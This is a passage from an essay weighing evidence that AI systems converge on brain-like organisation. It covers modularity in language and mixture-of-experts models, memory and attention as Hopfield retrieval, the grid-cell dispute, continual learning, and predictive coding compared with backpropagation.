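This need not contradict the finding that models without their language units can do nothing, because the two teams disabled different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units that distinguish sentences from gibberish, from the output of whole layers, through which all information about the text must pass. Han and colleagues chose neurons inside the feed-forward step that matter for narrow contrasts, such as between "the key is" and "the keys are". A model can lose some grammar and still understand a maths problem. So Han and colleagues showed that some grammatical processing is separate from reasoning, but not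 that a model can reason without any language.

The result is stronger evidence than the specialised transistors in the old games chip, because Han and colleagues took their four domains from neuroscience before looking for them in the models. They also checked that similar wording did not explain the overlap. GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those three from each other. This suggests the finer divisions come with the ability to reason.

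Even so, the modules are only loosely separated. Even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than we should expect by chance, since two random selections of 0.1% would share only about 0.05% of their neurons. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in brains, and that they assigned those tasks to brain networks based on what each network generally does. And the models learned from human writing, which may itself keep physical, social and mathematical topics apart.

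Han and colleagues argue that energy costs cannot explain the division, since training does not penalise a model for using more neurons. They favour interference as the explanation. To predict the end of a detective novel, a model may need logic, physics and an understanding of motives at once, and separate neurons would keep these from interfering with one another. This is plausible, although their experiment did not vary the amount of interference. A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems reasonable for the claim that learners with many different tasks will separate them. The evidence that learners must divide tasks in the same way as the brain is weaker.

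### Do experts specialise like brain areas?

In a mixture-of-experts model, engineers impose the divisions. The sub-networks, or experts, replace a layer's feed-forward step, and a router chooses a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The layer's output is

Σ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i for the token x and G(x)ᵢ is the weight that the router gives it, which is zero for every expert it did not choose. The model has to run only the chosen experts, so engineers can add weights without adding much computation. Mixtral, the model that Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mixtral of Experts*, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. It therefore uses only 13 billion of its 47 billion weights at a time.

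Jiang and colleagues found no obvious sign that experts specialised in subjects such as biology or philosophy, though they had expected that some might. The model used the experts in very similar proportions for biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The clearer patterns involved the form of the text. For instance, the model always sent indentation in code to the same experts.

Newer models show much the same thing. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, took the 20 features of a text that best predicted when gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, would use each expert, and grouped them by meaning. If an expert handles a single subject, all 20 should fall into one group. On average they fell into about 11, compared with about 17 for features chosen at random. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that some experts in another model's later layers had narrow jobs, such as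 closing brackets in mathematical typesetting. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that the leading experts for different subjects overlapped by about 87% in three models.

Part of the explanation is an engineering requirement with no obvious counterpart in the brain. Left alone, a router tends to send everything to a few experts and leave the rest untrained, so engineers usually add a penalty for uneven use. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router can avoid the penalty only by spreading each subject over many experts. Lasy and colleagues also suggest that unrelated subjects can safely share an expert because they rarely come up together. This fits the interference account, which predicts separation mainly for skills that a model uses at the same time.

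These models specialise by subject, but the specialisation doesn't follow the boundaries between experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons inside the experts of six models and selected the most important 6.25% for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples of different kinds and about 6% expected by chance. Some experts held more than their share of the neurons for a subject and received more of its text, but they also held neurons for other subjects. This explains why some researchers find experts with preferred subjects while others find no clear division.

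Ohmae and Ohmae's comparison between experts and brain regions therefore looks weak. The experts exist to save computation, and the specialisation that emerges in training does not follow the boundaries between them. Engineers can design training to produce specialised modules. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing a network's connections into clusters did not give the clusters meaningful roles, but making groups of neurons compete for inputs did. Han and colleagues cite a model whose designers trained its experts to specialise as brain networks do. A resemblance copied from the brain in this way has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

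### Are the brain's own modules innate?

The origin of the brain's modules determines what AI would have to converge on. One school of evolutionary psychology holds that natural selection shaped many specialised mechanisms, each for its own kind of problem. *Allocating structure to function* quotes examples from Barrett and Kurzban, including systems for perceiving speech, judging the number of objects and choosing food. On this view, an AI system would have to arrive in training at solutions that evolution took millions of years to reach.

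The essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, which also draws conclusions about the route to general AI, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that the cortex starts out as a fairly uniform general-purpose learner and that its modules acquire their jobs from experience. On this view, only the learning and reward machinery, a rough layout and a few simple circuits are innate. The essay's best evidence is an experiment from 2000, in which researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see. Some blind people who navigate by echoes also use "visual" cortex to interpret the echoes.

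These cases show that the cortex is flexible, but not that it starts out blank. The ferrets' rewired cortex worked less well than normal visual cortex. The same areas also develop the same functions in almost everyone, which would be surprising if experience alone determined those functions. Defenders of the essay's view can reply that an area's function depends on which signals reach it, so the same modules would develop wherever the nerves are laid out the same way. Han and colleagues also mention that children who lose an entire hemisphere to epilepsy surgery can develop close-to-normal abilities with the other. But a newborn horse can walk within hours, so it can't have learned everything from experience.

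Modules may also form without either a genetic plan for each one or much learning. Grid cells, which help animals keep track of their position, come in distinct groups that map space at different scales. MIT's *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes a model in which such groups emerge from gradual differences between cells and interactions between neighbours. *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020) reports units that responded selectively to faces in an image network with random weights. Such selective units are therefore weak evidence that either evolution or training favoured them.

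If experience creates most of the brain's modules, AI systems with similar experience and tasks should develop similar ones, as Han and colleagues' models partly did. If modules depend on genes or on the physical layout of the brain, AI may never develop them unless they are the best solutions to problems that AI faces. Most likely, genes set up the rough map of the cortex and experience supplies most of the detail. But both schools regard the brain's basic reward circuits as innate, so neither gives us reason to expect an AI system to acquire them just by learning about the world.

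## Are AI memory systems coming to resemble the brain's?

AI systems, like brains, separate fast storage from slow learning, partly for the same reason. The closest formal match is between the transformer's attention step and a mathematical model of how a network could retrieve memories. But brains keep turning new experiences into lasting knowledge, while a typical AI model's weights stop changing once training ends. The most famous claim of convergence is that networks trained to navigate develop grid cells like the brain's, but this result turned out to depend heavily on the researchers' choices.

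### Why a brain might need two memories

Interference between tasks, which may lead networks to form modules, can also erase old knowledge. Suppose a network with the output y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 0.5, and now has to learn to output 0 for (1, 0). If it trains only on the new item, w₁ falls to 0 and w₂ stays at 0.5, because the second input is zero. The network then gets the new item right but outputs 0.5 for the old one. If it had alternated between the two items, it would have reached w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, which is right for both.

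*A complementary systems account of word learning* describes the severe form of this problem, catastrophic interference, in which new learning wipes out what a network had learned before. Training the network gradually on a mix of new and old items prevents it. But an animal that has just found out where a predator lives can't wait for hundreds of repetitions.

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposes that the brain uses two systems to keep new learning from erasing old knowledge. The hippocampus stores a new experience at once and later reinstates the memory in the cortex, whose connections change a little each time. The paper argues that the cortex can absorb new memories without losing what it has already learned because these reinstatements mix them with others. The theory explains why damage to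 the hippocampus disrupts recent memories but spares old ones.

The two systems also encode experiences differently. The hippocampus represents similar events with distinct patterns of activity, so today's parking space doesn't get mixed up with yesterday's. The cortex uses overlapping patterns, so what it learns about one bird carries over to others.

Neuroscientists have since questioned parts of this account. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* points out that people can learn within minutes how events are related, which is too fast for a slow-learning cortex, and suggests that the hippocampus also does some of this learning. *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* argues that there isn't enough evidence for two systems that learn at different speeds. Both papers object more to the anatomy than to the reasoning about interference.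 Any system that learns by adjusting shared weights, including an AI system, still has to deal with interference.

### Where AI systems keep what they know

The researcher Nicolò Fusi says in Microsoft Research's podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?* that much of a chatbot's general knowledge is stored in its feed-forward layers. The conversation so far is in the context window, the text the model can take in at one time. Many assistants also save notes or whole conversations outside the model, and a search program copies the relevant ones back into the context when needed. Some programs that learn by trial and error also have a replay buffer.

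| Store | What it holds | When it changes | Closest parallel in the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | General knowledge and skills | During training | Slow learning in the cortex |
| Context window | The current conversation and documents | With every new word | Working memory |
| Saved notes and conversations | Facts and events from earlier sessions | Whenever the program saves something | Fast storage in the hippocampus |
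| Replay buffer | Recent experiences, such as moves in a game | During training | Replay in the hippocampus |

Saved notes resemble the hippocampus in function. Both store a single event immediately without disturbing general knowledge, and the event can be retrieved later from a partial cue. Engineers kept notes outside the model because retraining a large model for every new fact would be slow and expensive, and might damage what the model already knew. Of these reasons, only the risk of damage also appears in McClelland and colleagues' explanation of why the brain has two systems, and engineers would probably have built external notes even without that risk. A likelihood ratio of about 1.5 therefore seems fair for the claim that capable learners need a separate fast store.

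The context window and working memory have little in common beyond how people describe them. Human working memory holds a few items for a short time, whereas a context window can hold a whole book word for word. According to The Transmitter, the brain also keeps track of time through its changing activity, while a transformer only tags each word with its place in the sequence. ChatGPT therefore can't wait ten seconds before answering a question unless it runs a separate program.

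The replay buffer is at least partly borrowed from neuroscience. R&D World quotes Dharshan Kumaran, a DeepMind neuroscientist, as saying that parts of the network that mastered Space Invaders and Breakout were "inspired by complementary learning systems theory". The network stored recent moments of play and trained on them in mixed order, so that a run of similar moments would not dominate its learning. Lin's earlier version of replay is a better candidate for convergence.

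The theory has also grown since DeepMind borrowed from it. In *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland propose that replay, besides protecting old memories, lets the brain give extra weight to the experiences that matter most for its goals.

Assistants lack the link between the two stores. In the theory, the hippocampus gradually trains the cortex, but an assistant's saved notes don't train its weights. A developer may use old conversations to train the next version of a model, but then the developer decides what the model learns and when.

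### Attention as memory retrieval

In 1982 John Hopfield described a network that can recover a whole memory from a part of it. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, developed a modern version and showed that its retrieval step has the same form as attention. If x₁ to x_N are the stored patterns and ξ is the cue, the network returns

ξ_new = Σ pᵢxᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(β xᵢ·ξ) / Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ·ξ).

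The dot product xᵢ·ξ measures how well a stored pattern matches the cue. The formula for pᵢ, called softmax, turns these matches into weights that add up to 1. The result is an average of all the stored patterns, weighted toward the best matches, and β determines how strongly.

Suppose a network has stored two memories, a cup in the kitchen and a spade in the garden. Four numbers stand for kitchen, garden, cup and spade, so the memories are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). The cue is "kitchen" alone, or (1, 0, 0, 0). Its dot product is 1 with the first memory and 0 with the second. If β = 5, the weights on the two memories are e⁵/(e⁵ + 1) = 0.993 and 0.007, and the network fills in the cup by returning about (0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01). If β = 1, the weights are only 0.73 and 0.27, and the network returns a blend of the two memories. Repeating the step with β = 1 moves the blend steadily toward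 an even mixture.

Ramsauer and colleagues prove that, in general, well-separated memories come back individually, while similar ones come back as an average. They also found that attention mostly averages over everything in a transformer's first layers and over smaller groups in later layers.

In a transformer, the cue is the query q, the stored patterns are the keys kᵢ, and β is 1/√d, where d is the length of a key. The output is Σ pᵢvᵢ, where each vᵢ is a value, the information that a word passes on. The transformer computes queries, keys and values with separate learned weights, so it can search by one thing and return another, such as matching the key "kitchen" and returning the value "cup". *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) notes that the basic Hopfield step is the special case in which those learned weights leave their input unchanged.

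The modern version also stores far more. A classical Hopfield network with 1,000 units can hold about 138 random patterns if we accept small errors. The modern version's capacity grows exponentially with the number of units, and it usually retrieves a pattern in one step. A transformer needs one-step retrieval because it runs each layer only once per pass.

This proof relates two formulas, and it doesn't show that any part of the brain uses either of them. Hopfield's network was already a simplified model of memory. Ramsauer and colleagues also designed their version as a layer in a deep network, although they describe its match with attention as surprising. Averages weighted by similarity are useful for many other purposes too. Statisticians have used them since the 1960s to estimate an unknown value from known ones nearby.

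*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) discusses a proposal by Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield for how neurons could implement attention. One group of neurons holds the cue, and a second group contains one neuron for each memory. The keys and values are the strengths of the connections between the groups. This partly answers The Transmitter's objection that attention multiplies one set of activity by another, because here the keys are connections. But the brain would have to set those connections after a single experience. It would also need a new neuron for every memory, so the number of memories would no longer grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A transformer's keys are instead temporary activity, and its weights don't change during a conversation.

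### A transformer that keeps track of place

Whittington and colleagues then compared the transformer with the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine (TEM), which Whittington and Behrens had helped to develop as a model of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. TEM moves between places that each contain something, and predicts what the next one contains. For example, it starts at a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig, and then west. It has never gone west from the pig, so it can predict the cat only if it has learned that those four moves lead back to the start.

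One part of TEM tracks location by updating a code g after every move:

g_new = σ(gW_a),

where W_a is a set of learned weights for the action a, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The other part combines each location with what TEM saw there into a pattern p, and stores all the patterns in one table of connections, M = Σ pᵀp. When TEM presents a cue q to this memory, the result is

qM = Σ (q·p)p.

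Each stored pattern counts in proportion to how well it matches the cue. This is attention without the softmax.

Whittington and colleagues then rebuilt the model as a transformer, with three changes to the usual design. Queries and keys contained only locations, and values contained only sensory input. The model could attend to earlier steps but not later ones. It computed its location from its own movements instead of using a fixed tag for each step. This version learned much faster than TEM, although they had not tuned TEM for speed and don't call the comparison fair.

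The model's location code came to resemble grid cells. Each of its memory neurons fired in one place, like a place cell, and switched to a random place in a new environment. Real place cells don't switch entirely at random, because they partly keep their relation to grid cells.

Whittington and colleagues wisely base their case on the mathematics and explicitly not on the lookalike cells. The mathematics is good evidence because the transformer's designers were not modelling the hippocampus and the match is between the steps of a computation. But chatbots share only one of the three changes, which is that they look back but not ahead. TEM is also only a model of the brain, and it may be wrong. And people with severe damage to the hippocampus can still talk and understand speech, so the brain areas that do a language model's job probably lie elsewhere. Whittington and colleagues suggest that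 the cortex may have short-term memory neurons of its own. I estimate a likelihood ratio of about 2 for the claim that systems with many memories need to search them by content.

### Do networks that navigate grow grid cells?

Each grid cell fires at many positions, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Within one module, all the lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. Neuroscientists link these cells to path integration, which means tracking position by adding up one's own movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room.

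In 2018 two teams reported that networks trained on path integration developed grid-like cells. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei described theirs in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*. Andrea Banino and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind, reported in *Nature* that such cells emerged in a generic network. This looked like a strong example of convergence, because navigation alone seemed to have led brains and machines to the same unusual code.

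The first results had obvious flaws. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, point out that Cueva and Wei's lattices were square, and that Banino's cells were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Sorscher and colleagues obtained regular hexagons by ruling out negative activity and changing the target, the output that the network learns to produce. Each target cell was active when the simulated animal was near a certain point, and suppressed in a ring around that point. At a distance r from the point, its activity was roughly

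A exp(−r²/2a²) − B exp(−r²/2b²),

a narrow bump of width a minus a broader one of width b. According to their theory, such targets favour one particular spacing, and the ban on negative activity turns the pattern into hexagons.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often grid cells appear by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs, training methods and targets. Most networks could locate the simulated animal to within 10 cm in an arena 2.2 metres wide. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though the researchers counted a network as a success if a single unit looked grid-like and concentrated on settings that had worked before.

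Whether a network developed grids depended on its training target. Networks trained to report position as coordinates or as simple bumps did not develop them. The earlier papers described bumps of equal height, which also failed to produce grids, but their code used a differently scaled variant that did produce them. The width of the target also set the spacing of the grid, and the networks developed only one module, whereas animals have several. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target cells varied sizes and several firing positions each, as real place cells have, the networks navigated just as well but the grids disappeared. The researchers conclude that these models would almost certainly not have predicted grid cells if neuroscientists hadn't already discovered them.

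Sorscher's team replied that their theory already explained which targets produce grids, that the result was robust to the width of the target, and that simple bumps could work too. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues answered that the reply had tested only widths from 11 to 13 cm, while between 8 and 20 cm grids appeared at some widths and not at others. The new code for simple bumps used a different network with heavy dropout and produced square lattices, which vanished with less dropout although the network still navigated well. Schaeffer's group also pointed out that networks with no information about movement can learn grids from the ring-shaped targets, so path integration can't be producing them. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), the group concluded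 that the brain's grid cells probably have a different origin.

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), which members of both camps read in draft, offers a partial reconciliation. Dorrell and Whittington accept that the ring-shaped targets fit real place cells poorly. They are less worried about fine-tuning, since the brain could use the right settings. They think path integration instead explains why the lattices within a module are aligned. Models that only encode position produce lattices rotated by up to 30 degrees from one another, and adding path integration aligns them.

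Alignment makes the encoded position easy to update. If all the cells in a module are shifted copies of one another, the active cell and the direction of a step determine which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is. But alignment is wasteful for encoding position alone, because if one cell's activity can't distinguish two places, the whole module's can't either. Dorrell and Whittington calculated which code is best when neurons are scarce and can't have negative activity.

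| What the code must do | Best code if the readout is linear | Best code if the readout can be nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Encode position | Place cells | Cells that fire at several scattered places |
| Encode position and support path integration | One grid module | Several grid modules |

When neurons outnumber positions, place cells are best in every case. Schaeffer's group has itself trained networks that develop several aligned modules by adding explicit requirements of this kind.

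The surviving claim is therefore narrower than the one from 2018. Grid cells are a good solution for a navigator that has few neurons, cannot have negative neural activity and must update its position easily. A large AI model with plenty of neurons may never develop them. Dorrell and Whittington also have a stake in the argument, since their earlier work supplied the mathematical objective behind the models with several modules. A reviewer of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* for the journal *eLife* objects that it does not clearly separate using such models to test what grid cells are for from assuming that purpose and using the models to find out which biological constraints produce grid cells. If researchers adjust both the purpose and the constraints in the same model, the result is weak evidence for either.

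Brains and trained networks may use different mechanisms even where their cells match. In the brain, cells that respond to both position and direction seem to shift activity from one grid cell to the next, and measured connections fit this account. In standard trained networks, cells with striped firing patterns do the path integration, and the network can work without its grid cells.

The dispute also casts doubt on brain scores. Another team had reported that path-integrating networks predict activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as other mice do, yet Schaeffer and colleagues found few grid cells in such networks. They suspect that the networks score well because their activity is more varied, which gives the linear map more to work with. They measured variety with the participation ratio,

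(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If ten directions vary equally, the ratio is 10, and if all the variation is in one direction, it is 1. Networks with higher ratios had higher brain scores, and other teams found the same pattern in monkey vision and human hearing.

The likelihood ratio for the original claim, that learning to navigate produces grid cells, is close to 1 because the researchers knew what they were looking for and the result depended on their choice of target. The ratio for the narrower claim should be higher, perhaps 2, because several mathematical approaches now lead to that claim.

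### Learning after training

In the Microsoft Research podcast, Doug Burger describes someone who repairs an uneven step on the basement stairs, nearly falls the first time down, and is used to the new step by the third or fourth time. Subutai Ahmad of Numenta, a company that applies neuroscience to AI, adds that the brain can make such changes without affecting everything else the person knows. He regards this as very different from today's AI models.

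A deployed model can adapt within a conversation, and saved notes let it use a fact again months later. Notes work well for facts such as a user's job title or the layout of a project's files, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, because the model's weights, and therefore its default behavior, stay the same. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that language models can't learn continually as people do. If he is right, that would matter for forecasts of general AI.

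Google researchers have proposed models that change part of themselves while running. Titans, which Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni introduced at the end of 2024, combines attention with a small memory network M. For each piece of text, the model computes a key k and a value v, and measures how badly the memory predicts the value:

‖M(k) − v‖².

It then adjusts the memory's weights to reduce this error. Surprising text therefore changes the memory most, while older contents gradually fade. Attention processes recent text in detail, and the memory network keeps a compressed record of what came earlier.

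Nested Learning, a 2025 proposal from Behrouz and colleagues, extends the idea to many speeds, with some parts of the network updating often and others rarely. This is closer to complementary learning systems than fixed weights with a folder of notes are, although it has no separate store that replays individual episodes. The published tests of both designs used models far smaller than the leading assistants, so they don't show how well either would work at that scale.

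The designers had both engineering and the brain in mind. Ordinary attention compares every word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. That is reason enough to want a compressed memory. But the Titans paper also points to people's tendency to remember surprising events, and the Nested Learning paper compares language models to patients who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) proposes another new architecture, which its subtitle calls "the missing link between the transformer and models of the brain," and cites both TEM and its transformer version.

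Brain-like memory in AI systems would be better evidence that they and brains face the same constraints if developers had tried many kinds of memory in large models and kept fast storage with gradual replay only because it worked best.

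## Do brains and AI systems learn from the same kind of error signal?

Brains and AI systems both learn from errors, but it's unclear how similar their error signals are. Backpropagation gives every connection in a network its own correction. An experiment published in 2026 found that neurons in the mouse cortex also receive individual corrections, though it didn't show how the brain computes them. Predictive coding, a theory of the cortex, can reproduce backpropagation exactly, but only in versions that fit the brain less well. The closest match is still between dopamine and temporal difference learning, though newer experiments have complicated that comparison too.

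### Why backpropagation seemed impossible in a brain

Consider a chain with two connections. An input x = 1 passes through a weight w₁ = 2 to a hidden neuron, whose activity is h = w₁x = 2. That passes through a weight w₂ = 1 to the output, which is w₂h = 2. If the target is 3, the output is too low by 1, and backpropagation changes the weights in proportion to

w₁: 1 × w₂ × x = 1

w₂: 1 × h = 2.

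The first line would be hard for a brain to compute because the correction to w₁ depends on w₂, the strength of a different connection further along. A computer program can look up w₂ in memory, but a synapse seems to have access only to the two neurons it joins and the chemicals around it. Signals also cross most synapses in only one direction, so the error can't travel back along the same connections. The brain would need a second set of connections to carry errors backwards, and each would have to match the strength of its forward counterpart, which keeps changing as the animal learns. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem.

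In *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop Along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) regard weight transport as the smaller of two problems. The larger one is that a neuron affects the output through every neuron downstream of it, so information about its contribution to the error would have to travel back through all of them without being distorted.

Weight transport is less of an obstacle than it seemed. Zahid, Guo and Fountas (2023), in *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation*, describe several solutions. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the backward weights with fixed random numbers, and shallow networks still learned. Deeper networks did not, but they do better if the backward weights learn too. A solution from 1994 changes each forward weight and its backward partner by the same amount and also lets both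 decay. If both shrink by 1% at every step, less than 1% of any initial difference between them is left after 500 steps. These solutions tend to need extra machinery, such as a way to send weight changes from one pathway to the other, which may be just as hard to find in a brain. But the weight transport objection now rules out only the most literal form of backpropagation.

### How predictive coding learns

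Predictive coding is the theory that each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below, and that only the errors travel upwards. Millidge and colleagues list phenomena that the theory can explain, such as weaker responses to repeated stimuli and some illusions of motion. The theory also gives a learning algorithm that needs no separate backward pass.

Each layer has value neurons, which hold its current activity v, and error neurons, which hold the difference between that activity and the prediction it receives. Researchers who compare the algorithm with backpropagation usually let each layer predict the next one, from input to output. For a simple chain, the error at layer l is

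εₗ = vₗ − wₗvₗ₋₁,

and the energy of the whole network is half the sum of the squared errors:

F = ½ Σ εₗ².

To learn from an example, the network holds its input at the given value and its output at the target. The layers in between then settle, which means that their activity changes in whatever direction reduces F:

change in vₗ ∝ −εₗ + wₗ₊₁εₗ₊₁.

The first term pulls a neuron's activity towards the prediction it receives, and the second pulls it towards a value that would make its own prediction accurate. Once the activity stops changing, each weight changes in proportion to εₗvₗ₋₁, the error at one end of the connection times the activity at the other, both of which are available locally.

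In the two-connection chain, the hidden neuron starts at 2 and the output is held at 3. The energy is

F = ½(h − 2)² + ½(3 − h)².

Half the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.5 to 0.25 as h rises to 2.5, where both errors are 0.5. Predictive coding then changes w₁ by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and w₂ by 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, whereas backpropagation changed them by 1 and 2. Millidge and colleagues compare the error to tension in a chain. Backpropagation starts with all the tension at the output and passes it back link by link, while predictive coding lets it spread until it balances.

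Predictive coding only partly avoids the matching problem, because the settling step also uses w₂ to carry the error back to the hidden neuron. Zahid and colleagues call the remaining problem weight symmetry and consider it easier to solve than weight transport. In predictive coding, the forward and backward connections join the same two neurons, so a simple rule based on those neurons' activity would change both connections by the same amount.

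### When it equals backpropagation

In the example, strict predictive coding changes the weights in nearly the same direction as backpropagation, but by different amounts. There are two ways to remove these differences.

One way is to let the target pull only weakly on the output, so that the hidden activity hardly moves, and then scale up the weight changes to compensate. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz used this method in 2017, when they first showed the link between the two algorithms. The other way, called the fixed-prediction assumption, is to run the network forwards as usual, store its predictions, and keep them fixed while it settles. Here the predictions are 2 for both the hidden neuron and the output, and the output error stays at 1. The hidden neuron stops changing when its own error, h − 2, equals the error passed back to it, w₂ × 1, which happens at h = 3. Using the stored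 activity, the weight changes are 1 × 1 = 1 for w₁ and 1 × 2 = 2 for w₂, exactly as in backpropagation.

| Method | Hidden activity after settling | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2 (no settling) | 1 | 2 |
| Strict predictive coding | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Target's pull reduced to 1%, changes multiplied by 100 | 2.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Fixed predictions | 3 | 1 | 2 |

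Millidge and colleagues extended the result from simple layered networks to any computation that has derivatives. They built predictive coding versions of convolutional networks and two recurrent designs, and these did about as well as the same networks trained with backpropagation. They suggested that a brain could in principle implement a wide range of current machine learning architectures.

Many readers took this to mean that brains and AI learn the same way. A widely read 2021 post on the forum LessWrong was titled *Predictive Coding has been Unified with Backpropagation*, and some people saw the result as a reason to expect general AI sooner.

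In *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, Rosenbaum (2021) objects that the equivalence depends on the fixed-prediction assumption, which does not follow from the usual derivation of predictive coding. That derivation treats the brain as making a best guess about hidden causes, so its predictions should change as its guesses do. Rosenbaum also proves that, with fixed predictions and a full-sized settling step, each layer's error changes exactly once, in order from the output back to the input. Under these conditions, the algorithm is "just backpropagation with extra steps". Any brain circuit that could run it could also run backpropagation directly, so it is hard to see why one should be more plausible than the other.

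Zahid and colleagues add that the versions that match backpropagation usually reverse the direction of prediction. In the neuroscientists' theory, higher areas predict lower ones, so the idea of a cat predicts what the eyes will see, whereas in the matching versions the picture predicts the label. The reversed versions lose the theory's fit with the different roles of upward and downward connections in the cortex, which is one of its main attractions. Zahid and colleagues report that versions that keep the original direction consistently fail to exceed 80% accuracy at classifying handwritten digits, an easy test on which ordinary networks score well over 95%.

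The equivalence is a mathematical result that would hold whatever brains do, so it can't show that brains and AI have converged. It does make backpropagation in the brain seem less far-fetched, which gives anyone who had ruled it out some reason to reconsider.

Rosenbaum found that an image network's prediction errors for a picture of a triceratops were largest on the triceratops itself, even though the network had already identified it correctly. Those pixels mattered most to the answer. An experimenter who looked only for neurons that respond to surprise could therefore miss the error signals that backpropagation requires.

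### Slower, but getting deeper

If predictive coding were better than backpropagation, engineers might adopt it, which would make AI more brain-like. So far it has been slower, as Rosenbaum found when timing the training of two small networks, one on handwritten digits and one on small colour photographs.

| Method | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 8 seconds | 58 seconds |
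| Strict predictive coding | 31 seconds | did not learn |
| Fixed predictions, 20 small steps | 29 seconds | 848 seconds |
| Fixed predictions, full-sized steps | 13 seconds | 300 seconds |

Strict predictive coding was about as accurate as backpropagation on the digits, even though its weight changes were noticeably different. A learner evidently doesn't need backpropagation's exact weight changes to do well on an easy task, so an animal's good performance is weak evidence that its brain computes them.

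Zahid and colleagues prove that the versions of predictive coding that reproduce backpropagation can never be faster than it, even if every layer computes at the same time. An error moves back only one layer per settling step, so a ten-layer network needs at least ten steps, and each step lasts as long as the slowest layer takes. If nine layers take 1 millisecond each and the tenth takes 5, backpropagation handles them in turn and needs 14 milliseconds for its backward pass. Predictive coding needs at least ten steps of 5 milliseconds, or 50 milliseconds.

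Oh (2026), in *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation*, replies that predictive coding would be faster than backpropagation on a special chip. In this design, each neuron has its own small processor, which stores its weights. Updating a layer of n neurons once then takes time proportional to n, whereas a processor that handled the connections one by one would need time proportional to n². But the graphics chips that train today's AI also handle many connections at once, and an error would still need at least one update to cross each layer. Oh tested learning only in ordinary software, on five small functions. The design may save energy, but Oh hasn't yet shown that it is faster than the hardware AI companies use.

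Depth has been the other obstacle. In a chain whose weights are all 1, with a settling step of size η, the first error signal to reach a neuron d layers from the output is η^d times the output error. If η is 0.1 and d is 10, the signal is one ten-billionth of the output error. Standard 32-bit numbers hold about seven digits, so adding it to an activity of 1 changes nothing. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) say in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* that performance starts to suffer at about seven layers.

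Several groups have exceeded this limit since 2025. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network with 15 hidden layers that came close to backpropagation on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, rescaled the networks so that they could train stably with more than 100 layers, though only on simple classification tasks. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a ten-layer network on full-sized ImageNet photographs. The right label was missing from its top five guesses for 13.23% of test pictures, compared with 12.2% for the same network trained with backpropagation.

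Kerjan and colleagues got their best results by nudging the output slightly towards the target and slightly away from it, then comparing the states the network settled into. On harder image sets, this worked much better than setting the output directly. As the nudge shrinks, the weight changes approach those of backpropagation, for the same reason as in the third row of the first table. So predictive coding reached this scale in a form designed to approximate backpropagation closely. The result is impressive engineering, but little evidence that the brain's own method, whatever it is, would help AI.

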